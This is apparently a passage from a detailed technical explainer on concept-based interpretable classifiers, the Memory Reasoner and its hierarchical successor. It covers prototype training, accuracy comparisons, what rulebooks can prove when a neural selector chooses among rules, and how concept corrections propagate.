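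The amount of computation grows with the number of concepts times the number of rules. In the bird experiment, with 112 concepts and at most three rules per species, the calculation takes 336 factors per species and photograph, where a direct sum would have 3 × 3¹¹² terms. The researchers estimate that no run of any experiment needed more than about four and a half hours on an ordinary graphics card. The method is also available in the public software library PyTorch Concepts, whose function *torch_concepts.nn.functional.logic_rule_eval* evaluates stored rules from three role weights per concept.

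In the training objective, the sum over entries is inside the logarithm, so the model fits an example well as long as one entry gives the right answer and the selector gives that entry most of the weight, even if the other entries are wrong. If the rules were joined by an ordinary "or", a single true rule would be enough for a "yes", so each rule would have to be correct wherever it was true. The rules in this memory only need to be correct for the inputs that the selector assigns to them. This makes them easier to learn, but a stored rule is not necessarily true of apples in general.

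The same sum creates a problem early in training. The correction that a rule receives from an example is proportional to the rule's share of the sum. If the selector gives an entry almost no weight from the beginning, the entry receives almost no corrections and stays bad, so its weight stays low. Debot and colleagues therefore reset the selector's parameters at regular intervals but kept the rules, which gave neglected entries another chance to be selected. They did this every 10 passes through the data for the restaurant reviews, 25 for the birds, 35 for the faces and 40 for the digits.

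### Why the rules resemble typical cases

High accuracy does not guarantee informative rules. If every apple that the selector assigns to a rule is red, then "red" can be positive or irrelevant in that rule without changing the answers. Training for accuracy alone might therefore leave the rule empty. The selector could even determine the answer by itself and pick whichever rule produces it, since three suitable rules are enough to produce any answer for any input.

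Debot and colleagues wanted each rule to be a prototype, a description of the typical case it applies to. The idea comes from cognitive science research on how people form categories around typical members. Earlier networks compared images with stored prototypes that were patches of pixels, and viewers could not always tell what mattered in a patch. A prototype made of named concepts avoids this problem. It also has to work as a rule, because the model evaluates it logically instead of measuring its similarity to the input.

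To obtain such rules, the researchers multiplied the probability of the correct answer by an additional factor for every example whose answer is "yes":

∏ᵢ ( 0.5 · p(irrelevantᵢ | s) + p(positiveᵢ | s) · [ĉᵢ = 1] + p(negativeᵢ | s) · [ĉᵢ = 0] ).

Once the roles are definite, a role contributes 1 if it matches the example, 0.5 if it is irrelevant and 0 if it contradicts the example. The table shows the effect for two apples evaluated with the same rule.

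| Role of "red" | Both apples are red | One is red, one is green |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Negative | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

If both apples are red, the positive role scores highest. If their colours differ, only the irrelevant role scores above zero, so "red" drops out of the rule.

The additional factor could not achieve this alone, because an undecided entry that makes "red" positive or negative with probability 0.5 each also scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on the mixed pair. The ordinary probability of a correct answer breaks the tie, because the rule accepts both apples with certainty when "red" is irrelevant, but accepts each with a probability of only 0.5 when the entry is undecided.

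Debot and colleagues analysed this case of two examples with opposite values. In an uneven group, the result depends on a setting called β, an exponent on the probability of the correct answer. The larger β is, the more correct answers count relative to resemblance. Suppose a rule serves n red apples and m green ones, and the decoder makes "red" positive with probability a and otherwise irrelevant. Up to a constant, the part of the objective that depends on a is

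n · log(1 + a) + m · log(1 − a) + β · m · log(1 − a).

The first two terms come from the prototype factor. The third is there because the rule accepts a green apple only if "red" is irrelevant. The maximum is at

a = (n − (1 + β) · m) / (n + (1 + β) · m),

or at 0 if this is negative. After training, "red" becomes positive if a is above one half, which happens when n is more than 3(1 + β) times m. With β = 1 and nine red apples for every green one, a is 7/11, or about 0.64. The finished rule then requires "red" and rejects the green apples, even though it served them in training. With β = 30, the red apples would have to outnumber the green ones by more than 93 to 1.

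The selector can prevent such errors by sending green apples to a different rule, so an uneven group does not always reduce accuracy. The user sets β to choose how much a concept must vary before it drops out. The researchers used a β of 0.1 for MNIST addition, 1 for coloured digits, 3 for birds, 4 for reviews and 30 for faces. They recommend a larger β where some concepts are hard to predict, so that unreliable concepts become irrelevant more easily.

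Only examples with the answer "yes" contribute to the prototype factor, because a conjunctive rule that describes an example correctly is true for that example and so produces a "yes". For a tomato, the apple model has to select a rule that the tomato fails, so a rule that resembled the tomato would give the wrong answer. A "yes" therefore comes with a description of a typical apple that the fruit matches, but the rule selected for a "no" doesn't have to resemble anything, and many other rules that the fruit fails would have done equally well. Debot and colleagues list this restriction to positive explanations among the model's limitations.

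The CEBaB rulebook contains examples of these prototypes. One plausible rule for "positive" requires that neither the food nor the ambiance is bad and that the review does not mention noise. Another rule for "positive" requires that the food is bad and the service is not good. This rule could describe a few unusual reviews that were favourable despite a bad meal. The selector could also choose it for reviews that praise the food, so that the model answers "no" because the rule is false for them. Readers cannot tell from the rulebook alone which explanation is correct.

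Prototypes can also be long. The published rule for the sooty albatross has 19 positive concepts, among them grey wings, a black throat and a hooked seabird bill. The published bird rules omit negative concepts and put irrelevant ones in brackets. This rule has no brackets, so the other 93 concepts must all be negative. The full rule therefore has 112 conditions, and one wrong concept prediction is enough to make it false.

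### Accuracy compared with other models

Debot and colleagues compared the model with six other concept models and a network without concepts on six tasks. The tasks were CelebA, CUB, CEBaB, the two versions of MNIST addition, and coloured MNIST, in which the model classifies a red or green handwritten digit as even or odd.

Each figure is an average over three runs with different random seeds, and all concept models used hard concepts. Only the digit models learned directly from images. For faces and birds, the researchers passed every photograph through ResNet18, an existing image network, and trained all the models on its output. For reviews, they used the output of a BERT language model that they had first trained on the concepts and ratings. The bird task covered only the first 10 of the 200 species. The bird scores are ROC AUC, where 50 is chance, and the other scores are the percentage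 of inputs for which every output was correct.

| Task | Memory Reasoner | Decision tree | Best of the other concept models | Network without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST addition | 97.3 | 96.7 | 97.4 (neural network on concepts) | 83.3 |
| MNIST addition without 0 and 1 | 94.7 | 77.6 | 92.9 (concept embedding model) | 83.3 |
| Coloured MNIST | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 (XGBoost) | 99.2 |
| CelebA | 63.2 | 49.6 | 65.4 (concept embedding model) | 65.3 |
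| CUB, 10 species (ROC AUC) | 60.1 | 51.8 | 63.0 (XGBoost) | 64.1 |
| CEBaB | 85.1 | 83.2 | 83.8 (XGBoost) | 88.7 |

The decision tree is the most useful comparison for the Memory Reasoner, since a person can read both models in full. The two are about equally accurate when the concepts determine the answer, as in the complete version of MNIST addition and in coloured MNIST. When the concepts are incomplete, the Memory Reasoner is 17 points more accurate on addition and almost 14 points more accurate on CelebA.

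This lead must come from the selector, which receives a vector computed from the image and can therefore choose different rules for two inputs with identical concepts, while a tree gives such inputs the same prediction. In the complete version of MNIST addition, the researchers gave the selector only the predicted concepts and the model still reached 97.3%, so it doesn't need extra information from the image if the concepts are sufficient.

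Some of the other comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. The network without concepts did badly on MNIST addition partly because it had to learn from the sums alone, while the concept models also had labels for the digits. Its results also varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 8.7 points. On addition without 0 and 1, the Memory Reasoner's lead over the concept embedding model is 1.7 points, less than its own standard error of 2.0. On the bird task, even the best model was far closer to chance than to a perfect score, so this task is a poor measure of how well any of the methods recognise species.

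The reasoner predicted concepts almost as accurately as most of the other models on CelebA (86.8% compared with about 87.6%), and the differences on the other datasets were smaller.

The choice of settings is a more serious concern. For most models, Debot and colleagues picked the settings with the highest accuracy on validation data, or on the training data for birds and coloured digits, where they had set no validation data aside. For the Memory Reasoner, their appendix states that they also looked at the learned rules when choosing β and the sizes of the rulebook and rule embeddings. A careful user might well do the same, but it means that the published rules come from settings the researchers had already judged to produce good rules. The accuracy figures don't show how often other settings produce bad ones.

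The size of the rulebook hardly affected accuracy in a separate test on CEBaB, though that test did not measure how readable the rules were. A follow-up suggests that settings do matter. In *Integrating Local and Global Interpretability for Deep Concept-Based Reasoning Models*, Debot and Marra (2024) combined a locally interpretable model and a globally interpretable one into a single system with two outputs, and listed greater stability under different settings among its advantages.

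Later systems kept the selector and changed what it selects. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) replaced the logic rules with linear and other algebraic expressions and found that logic rules perform worse than these expressions when there are many concepts. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) extended the memory to include rules that define some concepts in terms of others.

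### Recovering known rules

Two of the tasks have known rules, so one can check the learned rulebook against them. One of these, MNIST addition, needs a rule for each of the 100 pairs of digits. The model had 20 concepts, ten for each image, and could learn up to 20 rules per sum. In all three runs, it learned exactly the right rules. When the researchers intervened on the concepts, replacing all predictions with the correct values, accuracy rose from 97.3% to 100%, so every mistake had come from a misread digit. With the same correction, the concept embedding model reached only 94.7% and the Deep Concept Reasoner 94.1%.

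A typical rule for the sum 3 requires the first digit to be 1, the second to be 2 and the other 18 digit concepts to be false. Those 18 conditions are redundant, because an image that shows a 1 does not also show a 7. The rules include them because the prototype factor gives a matching role twice the weight of an irrelevant one. The researchers omit negative concepts from the printed rules for brevity.

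Coloured MNIST tests whether the model can ignore irrelevant concepts. It has ten concepts for the digits and two for the colours, and the colour is random. In all three runs, the model learned five rules for "even" and five for "odd", one for each digit, and both colours were irrelevant in every rule. About half of the 2s are red, for example, so the irrelevant role has the highest score for red, as in the even split discussed above.

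The single rule "not 1, not 3, not 5, not 7 and not 9" also recognises every even digit. However, it leaves five digit concepts irrelevant, and each of these halves the prototype factor, so the factor is 1/32 of its value for a rule about one particular digit. The training objective therefore favours five detailed rules over one compact rule. Debot and colleagues count the detailed rules as the true ones, but someone who wants to know what makes a number even might prefer the compact rule.

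Both tests are also easier than real tasks, because the encoder gets more than 99.7% of the digit concepts right and the concepts fully determine the answers. The results show that training can find a complete set of correct rules under these conditions. For faces, reviews and birds, there is no list of true rules, so the researchers could only inspect the learned rules and judge whether they made sense.

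### Editing the rulebook

Because the rules are explicit, a person can change them, for example by adding a new one. The model then needs more training, because its selector has not learned when to choose the new rule. This training can also change the rules that the model had already learned.

Debot and colleagues tested this on MNIST addition with a memory of only nine rules per sum. After 300 passes through the data, some rules covered two pairs of digits. One rule for the sum 8 covered both 3 + 5 and 4 + 4. It treated the four concepts for these digits as irrelevant and required the other 16 to be false. This rule is also true for 3 + 4 and 4 + 5, which do not add up to 8, so the model was correct only if the selector did not choose the rule for those pairs.

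The researchers then automatically compared the rulebook with the true rules, added all but one of the missing rules, and trained for another 100 passes. Here are three of the changes.

| Sum | Pairs served by the learned rule | Rule added by hand | Learned rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 | 3 + 5 | 4 + 4 |
| 9 | 8 + 1 and 1 + 8 | 8 + 1 | 1 + 8 |
| 9 | 0 + 9 and 2 + 7 | 0 + 9 | 2 + 7 |

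In every run, the selector learned to use the added rules, and the merged rules became the correct rules for the remaining pairs. The prototype factor explains why. For an image of 3 + 5, the merged rule has four irrelevant concepts and so a factor of 0.5⁴, or 1/16, while the added rule matches every concept and has a factor of 1. Training therefore moves 3 + 5 to the added rule. The merged rule is then used only for 4 + 4, so its four irrelevant concepts no longer vary and each takes on a definite role.

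This is good evidence that added rules can improve the learned ones, but the conditions were favourable. The added rules were all correct and covered every gap but one, and an automatic check had identified them, with no human expert involved. The additions also enlarged the memory, and the main experiment had already shown that the model finds all the rules without help when its memory holds 20 rules per sum. A shortage of space was also not the only cause of the merging. Nine rules are too few for the sum 9, which has ten pairs of digits, but the sum 8 has exactly nine pairs and the model still merged two of them.

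Another experiment replaced the expert's rules with rules from a decision tree. The task was to predict one of the two ratings in CEBaB from six concepts. With only the tree's "yes" rules in its memory, the Memory Reasoner was more accurate than the tree. Its accuracy rose further when it could learn 15 more rules, and including the tree's rules then made no difference.

The model improves on the tree that uses the same rules. For given hard concepts, if none of the tree's "yes" rules is true, the selector cannot produce a "yes". It can only change a "yes" to a "no", by choosing a false rule where the tree would have found a true one. Adding a rule only makes it available to the selector, so an expert who adds the rule "red and round" for apples cannot count on the model answering "apple" for every red and round fruit.

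A person can also edit a learned rule by forbidding a concept's role in it. Setting the probability of the positive role to zero ensures that the rule never requires the concept to be true, and forbidding both the positive and the negative role makes the concept irrelevant. Debot and colleagues suggest using this to remove bias from a model, but they report no experiment on it. If a company used such a model to screen job applicants, it could make "male" irrelevant in every rule, so that the concept would not affect how the rules are evaluated. But a selector that receives the applicant's photograph could still apply one rule to men and a stricter one to women.

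## What can be proved from stored rules when a neural network selects among them

The Memory Reasoner's rules are fixed after training, so a computer can check them before anyone uses the model. Such a check could prove that, for every possible input, the model never answers "apple" when the encoder predicts "blue". But the task predictor also includes a neural network that chooses among the rules, and people can't interpret how it chooses. The value of a proof therefore depends on how much the rules allow the network's choice to change the answer.

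### Turning the rulebook into one formula

Debot and colleagues write the task predictor as a formula of propositional logic, which combines true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not". Each stored rule gets an extra variable, s₁, s₂ and so on, which is true when the selector picks that rule. Their example has the two rules "c₁" and "c₁ and not c₂":

(exactly one of s₁ and s₂ is true) and ( y ⇔ (s₁ and c₁) or (s₂ and c₁ and not c₂) ).

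The symbol ⇔ means that both sides have the same truth value. The selector's choice is a free variable, and the formula does not describe how the selector works, so a checker has to allow for every choice, including those the trained network would never make. The formula entails a property if every combination of truth values that satisfies the formula also satisfies the property.

| c₁ | c₂ | Rule "c₁" | Rule "c₁ and not c₂" | Possible answers |
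|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | false | false | no |
| 0 | 1 | false | false | no |
| 1 | 0 | true | true | yes |
| 1 | 1 | true | false | yes or no |

The formula entails "yes implies c₁", because "yes" is possible only in rows where c₁ is true. It does not entail "yes implies not c₂", because the model outputs "yes" when both concepts are true and the selector picks the rule "c₁".

Adding even one empty rule, which is always true, removes every guarantee about what a "yes" requires, whatever the other rules are. The selector can pick the empty rule in any row, so a "yes" becomes possible even when c₁ is false, and "yes implies c₁" no longer holds.

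In general, the answer is certain to be "yes" only where all the rules are true and "no" only where all of them are false. Otherwise, it depends on which rule the network selects. To prove that a "yes" implies some property, it is enough to check that each rule implies it. Debot and colleagues used a simple checker that goes through the possible combinations of concept truth values. This is easy for 12 concepts, which have 4,096 combinations, but infeasible for 112, where they recommend standard verification software.

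The model averages over its rules instead of picking one, but with hard concepts the guarantees stay the same. If every rule is false, the weighted average is 0, and if every rule is true, it is 1. With soft concepts, the model can answer "no" even when every rule is true after rounding. For example, scores of 0.7 for c₁ and 0.3 for c₂ satisfy both rules after rounding, but "c₁ and not c₂" evaluates to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the model answers "no" if the selector gives that rule all the weight. The guarantee "yes implies c₁" still holds, because an average above 0.5 requires at least one rule above 0.5, and both rules contain c₁.

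### What a correct rulebook guarantees

MNIST addition is the best case for verification because training found exactly the right rules, one for each pair of digits. Nine of these rules are for the sum 8. If the encoder classifies the digits as 3 and 4, all nine are false, so the selector cannot produce an 8. If it classifies them as 3 and 5, only one of the nine is true, so the selector could pick a false one and miss the sum.

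The formula therefore proves that the model never gives a wrong sum for the digits it has read, but not that it gives the right one, because it might answer "no" to all 19 possible sums. In the experiments, the model answered every test example correctly once it had the correct digits, but this result doesn't cover every input.

On this task, Debot and colleagues verified only that no "yes" relies on two different digits being present in the same image. A reader can see this from the rules, since each requires one digit per image and excludes the others.

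### The check on bald people

The other published check concerns CelebA, in a version with 12 concepts where the model has to predict black hair, wavy hair and whether the person is male. Debot and colleagues report that the rulebook guarantees "bald implies not wavy hair". The model has three rules for wavy hair:

- all 12 concepts are true, including "bald" and "blond hair";
- no five o'clock shadow, no bags under the eyes, not bald, no big nose, no bushy eyebrows and not chubby;
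- no arched eyebrows, not bald, not blond, not blurry and not chubby.

The rule that requires all 12 concepts can produce "wavy hair" for someone the encoder considers bald. Debot and colleagues set this rule aside, arguing that nobody is both bald and blond. That is reasonable about people, but the encoder predicts each CelebA concept separately, and nothing in the architecture prevents it from predicting both. The rulebook therefore entails the property only if we assume that "bald" and "blond hair" are never both true. A violation of the property is unlikely because all 12 concepts would have to be predicted true at once, but the proof should still state the assumption.

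For handwritten digits, the architecture guarantees the corresponding assumption. The ten digit scores for an image add up to 1, so at most one can exceed 0.5 and become a true hard concept. Designers could also make the scores for mutually exclusive hair concepts add up to 1.

If we grant the assumption, the same rulebook has other consequences, which the 2024 paper does not mention.

| Property | Does the rulebook entail it? |
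|---|---|
| Bald implies not wavy hair | yes |
| Chubby implies not wavy hair | yes |
| Bald implies not male | yes |
| Bald implies not black hair | no |

Once we exclude the rule that requires all 12 concepts, both remaining rules for "male" require "not bald". The model can therefore never predict "male" for a face that its encoder classifies as bald. One rule for black hair doesn't include baldness, so the model can predict black hair for a bald person. Baldness is probably so rare in the training photographs that prototype training made "not bald" a requirement.

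An auditor who tested only "bald implies not wavy hair" would have approved a model that gets bald men wrong, because that test doesn't check how the model treats them. Listing everything the rules guarantee about each concept would help, since auditors can learn as much from an absurd guarantee as from a missing one.

All these statements are also about predicted concepts. If the encoder does not detect that a man is bald, the model can still predict that he has wavy hair, and the proof remains correct.

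### Why three rules are enough for any answer

Debot and colleagues prove that the Memory Reasoner is a universal binary classifier. This means that it can match any yes/no neural network, whatever concepts it has. The proof uses three rules:

- the empty rule, which always gives "yes";
- a rule that requires all concepts to be true;
- a rule that requires all concepts to be false.

To produce "yes", the selector picks the empty rule. To produce "no" when at least one concept is false, it picks the rule that requires all of them to be true. To produce "no" when all concepts are true, it picks the rule that requires all of them to be false. The selector is a neural network that receives information from the input, so it can compute the answer itself and then pick a rule that produces it.

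The theorem requires more than three rules, but its proof needs only three. The proof therefore covers the bird experiment, which allowed at most three rules per species, although the theorem as printed does not. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* proves the same result for a successor model with only two rules, "c" and "not c", where c is any concept. One of these is always true and the other false, so the selector can always produce either answer by choosing between them. The same argument applies to the original model, so two rules are enough there too.

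The theorem explains how the model can stay accurate when its concepts are incomplete. But Debot and colleagues note that with the three rules used in the proof, the selector "simply becomes a proxy for y", and they conclude that the model is only as interpretable as the rules it has learned. They use prototype training to steer the model towards better rules, though this does not rule out bad ones.

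The proofs share a condition that is easy to test. If, for every combination of concepts that can occur, at least one stored rule is true and at least one is false, then the selector has complete control and the formula entails nothing about how the answer depends on the concepts. Conversely, any guarantee about the answer rules out some classifiers that the model could otherwise have matched, so a particular rulebook that guarantees something cannot be universal, even though the architecture is.

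### Published rulebooks that exclude little or nothing

Debot and colleagues trained models on CelebA with fewer and fewer concepts. Accuracy fell sharply for the models with a bottleneck but stayed high for the Memory Reasoner and the concept embedding model. When "five o'clock shadow" was the only concept left, the Memory Reasoner learned the same rules for each of the three tasks: "always", "shadow" and "no shadow".

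A model that sees only one true-or-false concept can give at most two of the eight possible combinations of answers about black hair, wavy hair and sex. The Memory Reasoner can give all eight, with or without a shadow. Debot and colleagues say that these rules are not meaningful, though they add that it makes sense to learn them from a single concept. The result is good evidence that the selector can replace missing concepts, and also evidence that high accuracy does not show whether the rules explain the answers.

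The rulebook for the CEBaB restaurant reviews has 12 concepts and several plausible rules, but the selector can still produce either "yes" or "no" for each label on any review with consistent concepts. The seven rules for "negative" include one empty rule, which gives "yes", and three contradictory rules, which give "no" because they require the food to be good, bad and unmentioned at once. The five rules for "positive" include one empty and one contradictory rule. The formula therefore allows the same review to be both positive and negative.

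In this rulebook, the six ordinary rules describe typical reviews but don't limit the predictions. They may still explain many individual predictions if the selector uses them often. Debot and colleagues interpret the empty "negative" rule as a sign that the other rules could not produce a "yes" for all the training examples that needed one. They do not report how often the selector picks the empty rule, so a reader can't tell whether it handles a few odd reviews or most reviews.

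Adding more concepts alone does not solve the problem. In the rulebook for all 37 CelebA concepts, one rule for "male" requires a moustache, a goatee, heavy make-up, lipstick, a necklace and many other features. Hardly any photograph can satisfy this rule, so the network probably selects it to produce a "no".

MNIST addition without the concepts for 0 and 1 lies between these cases. The model cannot express "1 + 3" and instead learns the rule "the sum is 4 if one digit is a 3 and no other digit concept is true". It also stores a rule with the same condition for the sum 3. When the encoder detects one 3 and no other digit concept, the other digit must be 0 or 1, and the selector has to determine which from the image.

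The rule explains part of the answer, and the selector determines the rest. The stored rules still exclude many answers. The model stores three kinds of rule for the sum 4: two 2s, a lone 3 or a lone 4. If the encoder reads a 2 and a 7, none of these rules is true, so the model cannot answer 4. For sums of 11 or more, no pair contains a 0 or a 1, and the model learned all the correct rules.

The rules for the sum 0 are worse. One requires that neither image shows a digit from 2 to 9, which is true for 0 + 0 but also for 0 + 1, 1 + 0 and 1 + 1. For the model to answer "no" for those three pairs, the selector must pick a rule that is false for them, and training produced several arbitrary ones, such as "the sum is 0 if one digit is an 8". This works as long as the selector picks that rule only for images without an 8. But this isn't guaranteed, so the formula allows the model to add 8 and 0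 and get 0.

Another stored rule for the sum 0 requires a 6, a 7, an 8 and a 9 at once. Two images cannot show four digits, so this rule can answer "no" for any pair but can never give a wrong "yes". For verification, a contradictory rule is therefore safer than an arbitrary rule that happens to be false on the training data. It becomes a serious problem when the same answer also has an empty rule.

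### Measuring what the selector adds

In the previous section's experiment on CEBaB, the Memory Reasoner beat a decision tree while using only the tree's "yes" rules. Given the same concepts, it could do this only by answering "no" for some reviews where the tree answered "yes". It could select a false rule for those reviews because every input follows a single path through a tree, so at most one of the tree's rules is true for any review.

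Suppose the tree would output "yes" because the food is good, but the selector picks a rule about bad service instead. The model outputs "no" and can correctly show that the service rule's conditions do not hold, but they also do not hold for many reviews that get a "yes". The displayed rule omits the information in the text that changed the answer.

Part of the gain could come from a difference in concept predictions, because the tree received its concepts from a separately trained network. In the main CEBaB experiment, however, the two models predicted concepts almost equally well, at 92.7% and 92.8%.

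The sidechannel test that Debot and Marra applied to the Deep Concept Reasoner can measure how often this happens. For the Memory Reasoner, switching the sidechannel off means ignoring the selector and joining all the stored rules with "or". The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the answer stays the same. With hard concepts, the model can answer "yes" only if some stored rule is true, so the two answers differ only when a stored rule is true but the selector's choice makes the model answer "no". The more often this happens, the lower the score.

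An empty rule makes the joined formula output "yes" for every input. On the CelebA rulebook with one concept, the test would classify everyone as a man with black, wavy hair, and the score for each task would be the share of photographs for which the full model outputs "yes".

All the models that Debot and Marra trained only for accuracy scored low. On MNIST addition, the Memory Reasoner was either accurate and completely dependent on its selector, or independent of it and very inaccurate. This is surprising, since joining the correct rules from 2024 with "or" would give perfect addition. It probably happened because they switched prototype training off in these runs, so training did not favor rules that work without the selector.

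The model was then given rules from a decision tree and learned three more. This version reached almost perfect accuracy and independence on MNIST addition. When the concepts contain all the necessary information and the rules are good, the model does not need to encode hidden information in the selector.

Their other remedy is to penalize the model during training whenever its answers with and without the selector differ. The user chooses the weight of the penalty and so decides how much accuracy to give up for independence. In the experiments, models trained with the penalty also responded more strongly to corrected concepts. Debot and Marra leave to future work the question of whether the penalty produces better stored rules.

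The score comes from a test set, so it has a margin of error. For a score of 60% on 1,000 inputs, Debot and Marra report a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but the formula they use gives about 56% to 64%.

### Two readings of an opaque selector

Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, defend designs of this kind. They call a system interpretable to a user if the user can interact with it and accurately forecast its outputs. Their example is a thermostat with 365 knobs. Only one knob works on any given day, and a light shows which one. The user does not have to understand all the knobs together or know why today's knob is active. They name the Memory Reasoner as a model that follows this principle.

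In the face, bird and review experiments, the selector receives a vector computed from the input, not the concept values. Correcting a concept therefore leaves the selector's weights unchanged, and a person can calculate the new answer from the rules. A user of the Deep Concept Reasoner cannot do this, because a correction there can change the rule itself. Before the selector has run on a new input, however, even a person who knows all the rules and concept values cannot predict the answer if some rules are true and others false.

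De Santis and colleagues (2026) present a model that selects among algebraic expressions. They argue that a finite set of expressions makes a model globally interpretable because a user can inspect every expression in finite time. They also acknowledge as a limitation that the selector "operates as a black-box", so users have limited insight into when and why it picks an expression.

Debot and Marra distinguish two kinds of interpretability. A model has functional interpretability if a person can read the function that produces the answer, as with a logic rule. It has representation interpretability if the answer depends only on information that people can understand, which in these models means the concepts. A Memory Reasoner that answers "male" by picking the rule "always" has functional interpretability but not representation interpretability.

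Suppose a bank approves loans with the two rules from the beginning of this section, where c₁ is "high income" and c₂ is "missed payments". A regulator can prove that nobody without a high income gets a loan, whatever the selector does. But if two applicants both have a high income and missed payments, the selector can apply "high income" to one and approve the loan, and apply "high income and no missed payments" to the other and refuse it. Each applicant receives a correct explanation, but the rulebook doesn't explain why the selector applied the stricter rule to the refused applicant, which is what that applicant really wants to know.

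The more answers a finite rulebook rules out, the more useful it is to a regulator. Published examples range from ruling out almost every wrong answer on MNIST addition to ruling out none on CEBaB. The rulebook is enough to explain an individual decision only if the neural network that selects the rule had no influence on the result. Any two rules that are not logically equivalent give different answers for some combination of concepts. The model can then treat two people who share that combination differently by selecting a different rule for each.

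An opaque selector is also a design choice. *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (2022) describes one version in which the selector that assigns inputs to simple predictors is interpretable, and another in which the selector is a neural network and only the predictors are interpretable. A third version sends difficult inputs to a black box. On a retail task, about 40% of inputs could go to an interpretable predictor without loss of accuracy.

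In a concept model, a fully readable selector would have to decide from the concepts alone. It would then give the same answer to any two inputs with the same concepts, and incomplete concepts would again limit its accuracy. Removing from the selector all information the concepts already contain does not work either. Debot and Marra point out that if the concepts are complete, such a selector would have no useful information left and would choose more or less at random.

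### Warning signs in a trained model

Users can check for signs of most of these problems before relying on the rules. None of these signs is conclusive, and some have harmless causes.

| Warning sign | Why it matters | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| An empty rule | The model can answer "yes" to any input | The selector uses it for only a few unusual inputs |
| A rule that no real input can satisfy | Together with an empty rule, it lets the selector give any answer | The model needs a safe way to say "no" |
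| A satisfiable rule that makes no sense, such as "0 if 8" | It permits absurd answers and weakens proofs | The selector picks it only where it is false |
| Accuracy that stays high when concepts are removed | The selector may be replacing them | The remaining concepts contain the same information |
| Many "no" answers although a stored rule is true | The selector overrules the rules | The rules are too broad and the selector corrects them |

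A decision tree trained on the same reduced set of concepts is a good control for the test that removes concepts. If the tree's accuracy also stays high, the removed concepts were redundant. If the tree's accuracy falls but the Memory Reasoner's does not, as happened when the concepts for the digits 0 and 1 were removed, the missing information must be reaching the answer through the selector.

To judge the signs that concern empty, contradictory or senseless rules, a user needs both the rulebook and a count of how often the selector gives each rule most of the weight, separately for "yes" and "no" answers. An empty rule behind 1% of the "yes" answers is a gap in the explanation, but if it is behind 90%, the selector determines most of those answers. These counts require only a test set and the trained model, and Debot and colleagues could have printed them next to each rule.

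## Rules that also define the concepts: the Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner

The proof about bald people assumed that the encoder never predicts both "bald" and "blond hair" for the same face. The rulebook could not guarantee this, because the Memory Reasoner has rules for the answers but none for the concepts. A neural network predicts each concept in a way nobody can read. Also, if a person corrects "bald", the prediction for "blond hair" does not change, however unlikely the combination.

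Debot, Barbiero and colleagues address both problems in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025). Their Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner also stores rules that define concepts in terms of other concepts. If every stored rule for "blond hair" required "not bald", the model could never predict both "blond hair" and "bald", and the proof would hold without the assumption.

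### How the concepts form a hierarchy

Each concept has its own rulebook, with five rules per concept for the CUB birds and ten in the other experiments. If "red" appears in at least one rule for "ripe", "red" is a parent of "ripe". A concept whose rules are all empty has no parents and is a source concept. The encoder predicts source concepts directly from the input, as in an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

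The encoder also computes a latent vector e, which can carry information that the concepts leave out. Every concept with parents has its own selector, a neural network that receives the values of the parents and the parts of e that belong to them. The selector gives each of the concept's rules a weight, and the model computes

p(cᵢ = 1) = Σₖ p(rule k | parents of i, e) · l(rule k, parents of i).

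Here l is 1 if the rule is true and 0 if it is false:

l = ∏ⱼ ( [j is positive] · [cⱼ = 1] + [j is negative] · [cⱼ = 0] + [j is irrelevant] ).

The published version of this formula lacks the last term, without which a single irrelevant concept would make a rule false. The paper's definition of the roles requires the term, and Debot and colleagues included it in the corresponding formula for the Memory Reasoner. As before, the rules come from trained rule embeddings, and training favours prototypes.

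The definitions must not be circular. If "ripe" depended on "sellable" and "sellable" on "ripe", the model could not compute either one first. It therefore learns a priority number for every concept. According to the formulas, a rule may mention only concepts with a larger number than the concept it defines, and the model makes all others irrelevant. A concept's parents therefore always have larger numbers than it does, so no chain of parents can lead back to the same concept. The paper's prose describes the opposite order, which would also prevent circles. The researchers also prove that, for any graph without circles, some setting of the model can represent it.

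Comparing two priority numbers gives a yes or no, which provides no gradient. Training therefore uses the yes or no in the forward pass but passes the gradient back as if the comparison were smooth, a method called straight-through estimation. The priorities and rules change together, so a source concept can gain parents later in training.

Computation grows with the number of rules per concept times the square of the number of concepts. For CUB, this means 5 × 112 × 112, or 62,720 roles. The researchers estimate that one run takes 12.2 hours on CUB and 33.1 hours on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

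### Correcting one concept in a graph of four

Suppose a model for sorting apples has learned these priorities and rules.

| Concept | Priority | Concepts its rules may mention | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 4 | none | only empty rules |
| soft | 3 | red | only empty rules |
| ripe | 2 | red, soft | "red"; "not red and soft" |
| sellable | 1 | red, soft, ripe | "ripe and not soft"; "ripe" |

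"Red" and "soft" are the source concepts. The priorities allowed "red" to be a parent of "soft", but training left the rules for "soft" empty. The second rule for "ripe" covers green varieties that soften as they ripen.

In poor light, the encoder gives a red, firm apple 0.3 for "red" and 0.2 for "soft". The model rounds both to 0 before using them, because an exact calculation would require weighing every combination of parent values, which takes too long when a concept has many parents. A person then corrects "red" to 1.

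| Step | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Values of "red" and "soft" | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Weights of "red" and "not red and soft" | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Truth of these two rules | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Result for "ripe" | 0 | 0.9, rounded to 1 |
| Weights of "ripe and not soft" and "ripe" | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Truth of these two rules | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
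| Result for "sellable" | 0 | 1 |

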